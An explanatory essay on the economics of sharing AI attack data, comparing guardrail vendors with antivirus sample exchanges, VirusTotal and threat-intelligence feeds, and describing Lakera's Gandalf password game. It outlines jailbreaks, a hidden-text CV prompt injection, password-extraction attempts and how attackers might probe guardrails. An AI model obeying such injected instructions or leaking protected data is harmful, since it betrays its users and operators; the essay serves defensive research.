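# Why AI security firms and labs withhold attack data, and what it does to shared defence

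## What AI attack data is and what a firm gains or loses by sharing it

AI attack data is the record of attempts to make an AI system misbehave, with any labels showing which attempts succeeded. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and "agents", which are programs in which a model also takes actions such as sending email or editing code. Security vendors collect attacks to build and sell guardrails, filters that check a model's inputs or outputs for attacks or harmful content. Competition organisers collect them by offering prizes to people who can make a model misbehave. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic collect them through their own testing and from researchers who report flaws.

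Each holder of attack data chooses what to publish, sell, share privately or keep. The choice also affects people who take no part in it. For example, a small company that offers its customers a language model usually has no attack data and relies on defences that others have built. Collective defence is the protection that all defenders have together, including that small company. The argument against private collections is that every defender must rediscover what another already knows, while the argument for them is that a public collection helps attackers and spoils tests.

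### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user whose request was refused might ask the model to play a fictional character who would answer it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as "direct" attacks because the attacker is the model's user.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It is indirect when the attacker hides it in material that the model reads. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one applicant's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it. The applicant deceives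 the recruiter without ever accessing the recruiter's system.

People in the field often confuse the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", and their datasets mix the two kinds of attack, as the security vendor HiddenLayer complains in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025). The paper draws a useful distinction. A jailbreak usually aims at output that would be unacceptable anywhere, such as extreme hate speech, while an injection often aims at an action that is ordinary in itself and harmful only in its setting. For example, an injection might make a recruitment system approve a CV, which is a normal part of the system's job. A record of an injection therefore means little without a description of the system under attack and of what the user wanted.

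### What a collection contains

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Their figures illustrate the layers of a collection of attack data. The bottom layer is raw attempts, of which 464 participants made 271,588 against 13 models, not counting duplicates. Participants could see how a model responded before asking for a verdict, and they asked for one 67,634 times. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, so the successful strings, the exact texts that worked, make up about 3% of all attempts.

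The labels, which record whether each attack succeeded, are a separate layer of the data. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it hid the attack from the user. An attack counted as a success only if the reply scored above 7 on every point. The organisers took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A higher threshold would have turned some successes into failures, so the labels depend on judgement as well as on what the agent did.

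Strategy descriptions are the layer above the individual texts. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to tag and group the attempts, checked the result by hand and identified 27 strategies, each with a name and a short account of how it works. The last layer is the test environment, which consists of 41 scenarios. Each scenario has a user's task, a place where the attacker may insert text, a harmful action to provoke and criteria for success.

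A defender gains most from labels and from the environment. Someone training a guardrail needs to know which texts worked as attacks, and needs harmless texts that resemble attacks so that the filter doesn't block honest users. In a review of public datasets, HiddenLayer recommended a labelled set of 5,000 rows but not a set of 602,000 rows, partly because the larger set lacked labels and partly because most of its attacks pursued one trivial goal. HiddenLayer sells protection and testing, so it has an interest in finding fault with public data, but ranking one free dataset above another does little for its sales. The environment lets a developer test a system with new attacks and repeat the test after every change, without anyone having to share a working attack string.

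Successful strings are the most useful data to an attacker because they need no further work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability it calls the "Goldilocks zone". A string that anyone can paste widens that range to include people with almost no skill. A strategy description helps a more capable attacker, who can write new variants from it. Failed attempts are of little use to either group, beyond saving some wasted effort.

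A rival vendor wants the raw attempts together with their labels, in bulk, which are the expensive part to produce. Gray Swan's competition had a $40,000 prize pool, and building scenarios and running models added to the cost. With the labelled collection, a competitor could train its own guardrail without paying for any of this. A list of 27 strategies would save it far less, because a competent security firm already knows most of them. A holder can therefore share some layers of the data with little loss and withhold others, as Gray Swan did when it published its environment but kept most of the attack strings from the public.

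### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Much of the argument about publishing attacks borrows from software security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the maker first and publish later, usually after 90 days. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Under those conditions, disclosure tends to help defenders more than attackers once the maker has had time to prepare.

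Language models do not meet the most important of those conditions. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with "parameterised queries", which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token, or word fragment, from all of it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. Blocking known phrases does not help much, because an attacker can easily reword an attack in endless ways.

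HiddenLayer observes that developers soon patch many known attacks, and that old datasets therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. But these fixes cover only a particular text and close variants of it, and the underlying weakness remains. In software, an embargo, the period between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, naturally ends when the flaw is patched, but for a jailbreak there may be no such date.

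Attacks may also transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model works on another. Dziemian and colleagues measured a good deal of transfer between rival companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares this to software, where a flaw may also affect several systems, and calls for coordinated disclosure for that reason. In software, one correction to a shared piece of code can fix every product that uses it, but when five AI models share a weakness to some style of attack, five developers have to retrain or refilter separately, so each needs to hear about it.

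Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged that publication improves security less in AI than in software. They were mainly considering the misuse of AI against society, such as forged voices and fake news, where the "vulnerability" is an ordinary human habit like trusting a familiar voice. Weaknesses in the models themselves fall somewhere between software flaws and human habits in how hard they are to fix. A developer that hosts its own model can install a new filter for every user at once, as easily as any software update, but the filter will be incomplete. A model whose weights people have already downloaded is harder still to fix, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

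There is also a limit to how much any attack collection can help defence. David C's main advice is to restrict what a system may do after it has read untrusted text. For example, a model that processes email from strangers should have only the powers one would give a stranger. Developers can follow this advice without seeing any attack data.

### Motives on both sides

The most obvious reason to withhold attack data is to keep a product advantage, since a guardrail trained on attacks that nobody else has may catch some that a competitor's misses. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. They attribute this to competitive incentives, but their survey covers what reporting systems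 do and does not measure motives, so other explanations are possible.

A firm may also withhold attacks to keep tests valid, even if it has nothing to sell. Once attacks are public, defenders train on them, and a high detection rate on those attacks no longer shows that a defence works. Dziemian and colleagues therefore keep most of their benchmark private and run it for others on request. This means outsiders must take the results on trust. HiddenLayer criticises public datasets but still calls them essential for transparency.

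The reason firms give most readily for withholding attack data is fear of misuse. HiddenLayer writes that it does not want to publish "truly dangerous data", but adds that attackers of average skill already have many effective tools. This weakens its reason for withholding, because one more publication changes little if attackers already have equivalents. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". They warn against relying on it too heavily, because people tend to picture the most capable attacker, who needs no help, and forget the many less capable ones.

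Legal risk alone can stop a firm from sharing attack data. Some attacks on image models produce sexual images of children, and Longpre and colleagues point out that merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) also mentions firms' worries that information shared in good faith could expose them to legal claims, or that records given to the US government could be released under freedom-of-information law.

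Contributors' privacy is another reason to withhold attack data. Data collected from customers' traffic may include names or business documents, which are slow to remove from hundreds of thousands of entries. People who attack models may also want to stay anonymous, but only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let them do so.

Firms have self-interested reasons to publish attack data. A dataset that other researchers use makes the firm better known to potential customers. Publishing probably helps with recruitment too, since security researchers can judge a firm by the data and methods it releases. The firm benefits more directly when outsiders study the data, because they may find patterns or build defences that it can then adopt for free. A firm may also share because it expects something in return. This works best in small groups, whose members can see who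 has contributed and exclude those who have not.

### Five vendors and five collections

These motives can leave everyone worse off. Suppose five vendors each hold one collection of attack data. A vendor that publishes its collection loses 3 units of sales advantage, and each of the other four gains 1 unit of protection.

If *k* of the other vendors publish, a vendor gets *k* by withholding and *k* − 3 by publishing, so withholding is better by 3 whatever the others do. For example, if the other four all publish, the fifth gets 4 by withholding and 1 by publishing. All five face the same payoffs, so nobody publishes and each gets 0, though each would get 1 if all published. If just one vendor withholds, the other four have no net benefit, because each receives 3 and loses 3.

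The example can also include harm from misuse, assuming that the public loses 2 units for every published collection because attackers read it too. When one vendor publishes, it loses 3 units, the public loses 2 and the other vendors together gain 4, a net loss of 1. If all five publish, the vendors together gain 5 and the public loses 10. If the five exchange collections only among themselves and nothing leaks, the vendors still gain 5 and the public loses nothing.

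Closed sharing looks clearly better on these figures, but shared data can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, broke with CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for reporting software flaws, after accusing it of passing details to third parties. If a shared collection leaks with probability *p* and a leak does the full 2 units of harm, closed sharing yields 1 − 2*p* per collection, which beats withholding only while *p* is below one half. Closed sharing also leaves out everyone who is not a member. If open publication would give outside defenders *b* units of protection per collection, it is worth *b* − 1, compared with 1 for closed sharing without leaks, so open publication is better only if *b* is more than 2, the harm from misuse.

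Vendors in a closed group are still tempted to withhold their data, because one that receives the others' collections and contributes nothing gets 4. The members can prevent this with a rule that only contributors receive anything, which leaves a holdout with 0, compared with 1 for joining. But the rule fails with four members instead of five, because each then receives 3, loses 3 and has no reason to stay.

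The calculation so far assumes that no one gains the 3 units of lost advantage. In a real market, rivals would gain much of it, since a customer who leaves one guardrail vendor will often buy from another. If all 3 units pass to the four rivals, publishing a collection leaves the vendors as a group 4 units better off, or +2 overall after subtracting 2 units for misuse. The following table gives the net result per collection for vendors and the public combined, assuming no leaks and no benefit to outsiders.

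| What happens to the collection | Lost advantage vanishes | Lost advantage passes to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Owner withholds it | 0 | 0 |
| The five vendors share it among themselves | +1 | +4 |
| Owner publishes it openly | −1 | +2 |

The owner still loses 3 units by publishing, so it still withholds its data. If every other firm published, a lone holdout would now gain 7 units (4 from protection and 3 from customers won from the others), against 4 if it published too. A firm may well be right that publishing would lose it customers, but that doesn't establish how much society would lose. The firm's best reply is that its competitive advantage funded the data collection, and that without this advantage firms would collect fewer datasets. To the extent that this is true, society loses too. In the example, open publication breaks even when 2 of the 3 units are a true loss to society and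 1 is a transfer between firms.

### Two economic models of sharing

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which member firms exchange information about attacks. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that each want to minimise the sum of their security spending and their expected loss from a breach. For firm 1 that sum is *P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂)·*L*₁ + *x*₁, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two firms' spending, *θ*₂ is the share of its security information that firm 2 passes on, *P* is the probability of a breach at firm 1, and *L*₁ is the loss if one occurs. Spending by either firm lowers *P*, with diminishing returns.

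By design, the model excludes rivalry. A firm's loss does not depend on whether the other firm suffers a breach, and neither gains sales from the other's breach. If some authority can enforce sharing at no cost, each firm spends no more than before and its total expected cost falls. Security may go up or down, because a firm may take part of the benefit as savings. But if the firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything.

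That result is surprising when firms don't compete for customers, but a special case of the model shows how it arises. Suppose that each firm would spend 10 on security if alone, that each passes on half of what it learns, and that shared spending by a partner replaces a firm's own spending one for one. Each firm then spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from its partner, which gives it the same security as spending 10 alone. If firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 must spend 10 again. Half of that still reaches firm 1, which now needs to spend only 5. Firm 1 therefore saves 1.67 by withholding its data, while its partner spends 3.33 more, and firm 2 has the same incentive to stop sharing.

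Gordon and colleagues propose a theoretical remedy in which the sharing body charges each member for the losses other members actually suffer, and pays it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect under ideal sharing. Each member then has reason to care about the others' breaches as much as its own. The body would need to know every member's losses and how each member's spending affects its risk, which is a lot to require. They also cite a 2002 survey of what companies did at the time, in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

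Gal-Or and Ghose instead model two firms that sell competing products. Each firm first decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sets its price. Sharing carries a "leakage cost", because news of a firm's breaches may get out and frighten its customers. It may also create a "demand spillover", in which one firm's sharing raises demand for the other's products because buyers trust both firms' products more when they know the firms are cooperating on security.

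If that spillover is positive, both firms share some of their information but never all of it, and if it is negative they share none. When firm 1 shares, demand for firm 2's product rises, so firm 2 can charge more and firm 1 is under less pressure to cut its own price. This incentive is why firms in the model share more when their products are closer substitutes, although one might expect fierce competitors to share less. Larger firms also share more. Even so, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the best level for firms and consumers together is higher still.

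In one variant, firms have less incentive to share because security costs grow with sales and shared information lowers those costs, which lets a rival compete more aggressively on price. A hosted guardrail's costs do grow with sales, since each prompt it screens takes computing time, but it is uncertain whether shared attack data would lower them.

The two models disagree about whether firms will share anything voluntarily, and which one better fits AI security depends on how customers behave. If buyers trust guardrails in general more when vendors pool their data, the price mechanism of Gal-Or and Ghose can operate. If buyers look only at which vendor scores best on a test, the five-vendor example fits better. Neither model accounts for misuse of the shared data. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a leak harms the firm that shared, through lost sales, and in Gordon and colleagues' model, shared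 information reaches only the partner firm. Their common finding that firms left to themselves share too little therefore supports closed exchange between defenders. It does not extend to open publication, where the harm to third parties must first be subtracted from the benefits.

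## How antivirus and threat-intelligence firms came to share samples

Antivirus firms faced a similar choice in the early 1990s and decided to share malware samples (the malicious files) with each other while competing on the products they built from them. Antivirus software at the time relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that match known malicious files, so a firm could do little against a virus its researchers had never seen.

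### Exchange among rival laboratories

Sample sharing began among individual researchers. *CARO* (Skulason, 1994) describes the Computer Anti-virus Research Organisation, an informal club that started in December 1990 with fewer than ten members and had nearly 30 by 1994. At meetings, one member would bring a portable server, and the others would plug in their laptops, upload their recent viruses and download everyone else's. Researchers joined in their own names and usually remained members when they changed employers. Skulason, a founding member, adds that marketing departments did not always like their technical staff socialising with competitors.

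The club controlled the risk of misuse by choosing its members carefully. Any member could veto an applicant, and applicants whom few members knew usually failed because too many people abstained. The club turned away virus writers and people who only wanted to collect viruses.

By 2011, antivirus firms exchanged samples automatically. Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish firm F-Secure explains in BetaNews' *Anti-malware vendors unite to fight cybercriminals* (2011) that every major laboratory encrypted its new viruses each day and sent them to its competitors. A sample that reached one vendor therefore reached all of them. Hypponen says antivirus firms cooperate because they have a common enemy, unlike makers of word processors. Wolf (2012), in *MUTE*, cites a manager at the German firm Avira who gave a more practical reason, that no firm can be the first to find every virus.

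Wolf later decided which files Avira shared and with whom, so a firm still needed each partner's agreement. Exchanging samples in pairs also becomes unwieldy as a group grows, since 20 firms need 190 arrangements. According to Wolf, the industry discussed a central exchange for years but never built a workable one for files, because of politics and the cost of hardware. In 2011 Wolf and colleagues from several firms started one for malicious web addresses, which take up far less space than files. Dmitry Gryaznov of McAfee complained that a huge percentage of the samples in circulation were duplicates.

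Antivirus laboratories cooperated with each other, but their products did not always make it easy for customers to share samples. Wesemann (2011) complained in *AV software and "sharing samples"* that when antivirus software caught a file, it often let the customer only delete the file or send it to that software's vendor. A customer who also wanted to warn a rival vendor had to work to get the file out.

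### VirusTotal and its 2016 rule

VirusTotal, a service that began in 2004 and now belongs to Google, does for files what the laboratories had failed to build for themselves. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes the process:

1. A user uploads a suspicious file, free of charge.
2. VirusTotal runs the file through more than 70 antivirus scanners and other tools, and records each scanner's verdict and its name for the threat.
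3. The user sees the results, and so do the firms whose scanners took part. A firm whose scanner missed a file that 40 others flagged then knows what to examine.
4. VirusTotal keeps the file, and antivirus partners and paying customers can search the collection and download files to study.

VirusTotal users in effect share their files in exchange for scan results. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* warns that businesses on VirusTotal's premium services can read whatever an organisation uploads, including confidential documents. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes an alternative that keeps the file from third parties, but the user then gets no verdicts from the partner scanners.

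By 2016 VirusTotal was receiving about 1.2 million files a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. Security firms could pay for access without contributing a scanner. A Trend Micro executive claimed in Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* that some smaller firms had stopped maintaining their own detection data and used other vendors' verdicts instead.

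VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) introduced a rule that companies selling scanning must add their own scanner to the public service to keep receiving the other scanners' results through VirusTotal's automated interface. New scanners also need a certification or independent reviews that follow the practices of AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus testing. The same post restated two older restrictions: vendors must not copy each other's detections without checking them, and nobody may use VirusTotal results to compare products. The ban on comparisons probably makes vendors more willing to contribute, since rivals may not use a vendor's poor results in advertising.

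The rule restricted access to verdicts but not to files. Palo Alto Networks (2016), a security firm that subscribed to VirusTotal, told its customers that companies that did not share their own evaluations had lost unlimited access to ratings, but that subscribers could still get every file sample. In the terms used earlier for AI attack data, VirusTotal kept selling the raw attempts to all subscribers but reserved the labels for contributors. This makes sense because the vendors supply the labels, while the files come from the public.

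There is little evidence on how well the rule worked. SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars* reports that the rule looked at first like a coup by established vendors against newer ones, but that at least four of the newer firms then joined AMTSO. That suggests some of them chose to meet the conditions, but it doesn't show that detection improved.

Google owns VirusTotal and also competes with its contributors. When Google launched a paid threat-intelligence product built partly on VirusTotal, VirusTotal's founder promised in *VirusTotal's Mission Continues* (Quintero, 2024) that the product would get the same access to the pooled data as every other partner. Outsiders have no obvious way to check this. VirusTotal (2025) later announced new access tiers. Contributing vendors get discounts and a free feed of "blindspots", presumably files that their own scanners missed. Small teams pay from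 $5,000 a year for non-commercial use, and there is no tier for security vendors that contribute no detections.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance and ISACs

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closed group, made up mostly of security vendors, that requires its members to share threat intelligence. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec founded it in 2014, and it became a non-profit organisation in 2017. Each member must regularly submit a minimum amount of intelligence to a shared platform, so a vendor cannot join just by paying a fee. Submissions earn points, with more for those that explain how an attacker used a file or address, and each member has to reach a minimum score. Members may meet any such rule with material of little value, as the duplicates in the old antivirus exchanges suggest.

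An ordinary ISAC asks less of its members. They usually qualify by belonging to an industry and often pay a fee, but need not contribute a set amount of threat data. A member that notices an attack sends the centre a report and says how widely it may be shared. The centre's analysts check the report, remove details that identify the victim, compare it with other reports and send members a warning with advice. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* stresses the value of tailoring these warnings to a sector, and for that reason opposes the separate AI-ISAC that the US government proposed in 2025. Centres for different industries also exchange intelligence through a national council.

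Most centres mark reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on.

| Marking | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
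| CLEAR (formerly WHITE) | Anyone |

The markings do not technically prevent anyone from sharing a document. ThreatDown notes that a recipient who uploads a restricted document to VirusTotal breaks the terms and may receive no more reports. The sender can impose that penalty only if it finds out who leaked the document.

### How far the feeds overlap

Two studies of threat-intelligence feeds give some idea of how much each holder knows that others do not. A feed is a regularly updated list of indicators, which are signs of an attack. Common indicators include the internet address of a machine that sent malware and a file hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that identifies the file.

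*Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 study by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes over about eight months. The feeds came from public lists, a closed exchange run by Facebook and two paid services. In four of the six threat categories for addresses, including malware and spam, more than 97% of addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for machines that guess passwords and 73% for machines that scan the internet for weaknesses. In six of the eight hash feeds, more than 95% of the hashes appeared in no other feed.

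Li and colleagues also compared the scanning feeds with data from a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where almost any traffic is unsolicited. This tested whether the feeds, despite their low overlap, together covered most scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million addresses that appeared to be scanning. All the scanning feeds together listed under 2% of these, and only about 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day. Most feeds listed a typical scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it.

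Most of these feeds were free or fairly cheap. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues studied two leading vendors at the expensive end of the market, where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The vendors' licences forbid customers to share the data, so one researcher interned with a customer and analysed the data there. It covered 2013 to 2018 and included 420,173 indicators.

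Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. For these groups, the average overlap between the two vendors' indicators was 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for internet addresses and 4.0% for domain names. In a comparison not limited to those groups, 13% of vendor 1's indicators were also in vendor 2's feed, and 1.3% of vendor 2's were in vendor 1's. Four large free feeds contained less than 1% of either vendor's indicators.

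When both vendors did list an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average. Vendor 1 was first in 16 cases and vendor 2 in 28, so neither was simply copying the other. But 44 cases is a very small sample, and it probably over-represents long-lived indicators, because an address that attackers abandon after a week is unlikely to appear in a second feed a month later.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and 3 in Japan. All 14 valued context that helped them understand an alert, and 11 wanted data clean enough to feed into automatic systems. Only half mentioned coverage, by which they meant coverage of threats to their own sector or region rather than a complete list. Only three mentioned price. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had "negative value" because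 its false alarms wasted so much time.

These buyers mainly wanted to save their analysts' time. The sample is too small to represent the whole market, but it suggests why vendors feel little pressure to pool their data. Customers notice false alarms but may never discover an attack that the feed missed, so a vendor can keep its customers despite large gaps in its coverage. Buyers of AI guardrails may well behave the same way, since they hear complaints from honest users whom the filter blocks but may never learn of the attacks it lets through.

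### What low overlap says about the cost of hoarding

When two vendors' data barely overlap, withholding it deprives each vendor's customers of nearly everything the other vendor knows, but sharing it might still leave both vendors without most malicious indicators. A rough calculation with Bouwman and colleagues' figures shows why. Suppose that both vendors draw independently from one population of malicious indicators, and that each indicator is equally easy to find. Vendor 2 then has 13% of the population, since it has 13% of the part that vendor 1 found. By the same reasoning, vendor 1 has 1.3%. Together they would have 13% + 1.3% − 0.2%, or about 14%.

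On these assumptions, pooling would give vendor 1's customers about eleven times their current coverage, but would raise coverage for vendor 2's customers only from 13% to 14%. Vendor 2 would therefore give a competitor far more than it received. Even after pooling, both vendors would miss about 86% of the indicators, so hoarding would explain only a small part of the gap in their customers' coverage.

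The assumptions are doubtful, however, and other explanations for low overlap would change the result. Li and colleagues suggest that the population is so large that each feed can only sample it, which fits the calculation. They also point out that feeds collect data in different ways and that attackers do not target everyone equally. If vendor 1 mostly protects banks and vendor 2 mostly protects governments, each may cover its own customers' threats well, and the other's indicators would add little. Attackers may also use an address against one victim and then discard it, in which case a shared warning protects nobody else.

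Errors also lower the measured overlap. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox in feeds meant to list malicious machines, and a mistake that appears in only one feed counts as a unique indicator. Bouwman and colleagues had to match the different names vendors use for the same attackers, and wrong matches would make the overlap look smaller.

Low overlap sometimes means that a source is contributing new information. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* studied a large community that shared threat data during the Covid-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems already knew 58.4% of the domains on the community's whole blocklist when they were listed, but only 25.1% of those related to Covid-19. The community was evidently most useful against a new kind of threat that established services did not yet detect well.

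Overlap figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The harm from withholding data is easier to see in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* (Clayton and Moore, 2008), which followed what happened to the attacks. It examined companies that banks hire to remove fake banking websites. These companies did not share their lists of fake sites with each other, but two of them gave their lists to the researchers. Company A might know of a site that imitated a bank but do nothing because the bank was company B's client, while company B could not act because it did not know about the site.

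Fake sites on free web hosting lasted 4.3 hours on average when the responsible company knew about them and 114.7 hours when it did not. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' own account on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the general delay at about five days when the company never learned of a site and two days when it learned late. The researchers estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. This rough figure assumes that a company would have removed the unknown sites as fast as the known ones.

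Sharing would have benefited the companies very unequally here as well. Clayton and Moore estimated that over six months, it would have reduced the money at risk from $276 million to $113 million for company A's client banks, but only from $32 million to $28.5 million for company B's. They caution that company B may have done better partly because its clients were smaller.

Eric Olson, a vice president at Cyveillance, a company in this business, objected in a comment on the blog post. He argued that finding fake sites takes heavy investment, and that the best companies would leave the market if they had to give their data to weaker rivals. The study measured how long sites stayed up, not how much companies would invest under different rules, so it can't show whether he was right. Clayton and Moore suggested a members' club that would keep out newcomers with nothing to offer, and said that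 companies could share feeds without making them free. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that Moore tried and failed to persuade the companies to share.

Antivirus laboratories had a better reason to cooperate than companies that remove fake bank websites. Any virus might reach any vendor's customers, so each laboratory could expect to benefit from the samples it received. A removal company doesn't benefit from a list of sites it already knows about or sites that imitate banks it doesn't serve. A company with good detection therefore gains little from sharing, while its rivals become more attractive to the banks.

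### What carries over to AI attack data

AI vendors are closer to antivirus firms in this respect, because attacks often transfer between models and a jailbreak that one vendor finds may well threaten another's customers. Like antivirus firms, which share samples but compete on products, guardrail vendors could exchange attack texts and still compete on the filters they train with them. A service modelled on VirusTotal could run each suspicious text through many guardrails and share the verdicts only with vendors that had contributed a guardrail.

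If such a service were open to everyone, attackers could use it to test prompts against guardrails, just as malware writers can use VirusTotal to see which scanners miss their files. The problem would be worse for prompts, because they are usually much quicker to rewrite than malware. The operator would probably have to hide the guardrails' verdicts from ordinary users, who would then have less reason to upload anything.

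Jailbreaks have no good equivalent of the file hash. A hash identifies one malware file exactly, so firms can compare lists, remove duplicates and block the file with very little risk of blocking anything else. A list of known jailbreak texts will not match one that an attacker has reworded. However, a slightly altered malware file also gets a new hash, and antivirus researchers wanted the file itself partly so that they could write a detection for the whole family. A jailbreak text can serve a similar purpose if a guardrail trained on it learns to recognise variants.

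Labels on AI attacks also go out of date sooner than labels on malicious files. Li and colleagues assume that a malicious file stays malicious because its contents do not change. A jailbreak that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, and whether a prompt injection does harm depends on the system that reads it. In this respect, attack data is more like a list of internet addresses, which Li and colleagues treated as valid for 30 days when a feed gave no expiry date. A shared collection would need to record the date, model version and task for each successful attack.

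AI attack data also often costs more to collect, which strengthens Olson's objection. Antivirus firms received many of their samples from customers whose computers were under attack, whereas much AI attack data comes from competitions and paid testers. Attacks that guardrails detect in customers' traffic are cheaper to collect and closer to the antivirus case, but a vendor would have to remove customers' private information before sharing them, and Traffic Light markings would not adequately protect any that it missed.

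## Lakera: publishing part of a commercial attack collection

Lakera, an AI security company with head offices in Zurich and San Francisco, gets much of its attack data from volunteers who play a free online game called Gandalf. It uses the attacks to build Lakera Guard, a guardrail it sells to businesses. Lakera has published several hundred thousand attacks and says it holds tens of millions.

### How Gandalf produces labelled attacks

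In Gandalf, Lakera gives a language model a secret password, and the player tries to make the model reveal it. The player writes messages to the model and types any guess into a separate box. A correct guess takes the player to the next level, where the password has a stronger defence.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-level version of the game that Lakera ran as an experiment in October and November 2024. The first level had no defence, and the second told the model to keep the password secret. The next three came in random order, and each added a different defence: a program that blocked messages or replies containing certain words, a second call to the model to check each exchange, or a much longer set of instructions. The last level combined these defences, and about 3% to 6% of the players who reached it got through.

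An attack is labelled successful when the player guesses the password correctly. A program would often miss a success, because the model may reveal the password in a disguised form that only a person would recognise. A player has to understand the reply to advance, so Lakera gets a human judgement of each success for free. When Pfister and colleagues later sent old messages to a newer model, with no player to read the replies, they had trouble telling which replies revealed the password. The label is more reliable for a session (one player's whole effort at one level) than for a single message, since a player may work out the password from several partial hints.

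The game is also a cheap way to collect attacks. More than a million people have played since May 2023. They have submitted over 40 million messages and guesses and spent a combined total of more than 25 years playing. Twenty-five years of continuous work at an assumed $50 an hour would cost about $11 million. Professional testers would probably have found more in that time, but Lakera paid only to build the game and run the models.

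Lakera uses the same data in its product. It said at its launch that Lakera Guard was "powered by a proprietary database" combining Gandalf's attacks with open-source datasets and the company's own research (Lakera, 2023). Gandalf is also advertising for the company. Over half a million people had played it by the launch, and Microsoft uses it for security training, according to Fortune (2024).

A game like this records the order of each player's attempts, so it can also answer research questions that a list of attack texts cannot. Pfister and colleagues used that record to test a rule that ends a session once a defence has flagged three messages. Combined with the last level's defences, the rule stopped 75% of the attacks that no defence had caught on its own. The rule also shuts out some honest users, and they measured this effect with harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Lakera published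 the attacks, the harmless prompts and the code, so other developers can repeat the analysis or try a different rule.

### What Lakera has published

In August 2026, Lakera had 11 datasets listed on Hugging Face, a website where companies and researchers share models and data. One is unrelated to attacks, and five contain extracts from the 2024 experiment or extra material for analysing it. The table below lists the other five with the date each was last updated, so some may have first appeared earlier.

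| Dataset | Rows | Last updated | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf sample | 1,000 | February 2025 | Attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions |
| Gandalf summarisation | 140 | February 2025 | Attacks on a model that summarises the player's text |
| Mosscap | 279,000 | February 2025 | Attempts from a spin-off of the game |
| Gandalf trial | 339,000 | May 2025 | Messages and password guesses from the 2024 experiment |
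| b3 "weak" | 630 | November 2025 | Weaker attacks on AI agents |

Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap* explains that Lakera made Mosscap with the AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker conference. The Mosscap set is easy to confuse with the trial set because both contain about 279,000 messages. The trial set also includes some 59,000 password guesses, which bring it to 339,000 rows.

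These five sets total about 620,000 rows. Their share of Lakera's collection is hard to determine because the company's figures don't agree. Lakera claimed nearly 30 million "attack data points" in October 2023, and by September 2025 the figure for Gandalf was more than 80 million. In the same year, Pfister and colleagues counted just over 40 million messages and guesses. Lakera has therefore published between 0.8% and 1.5% of what it says it has.

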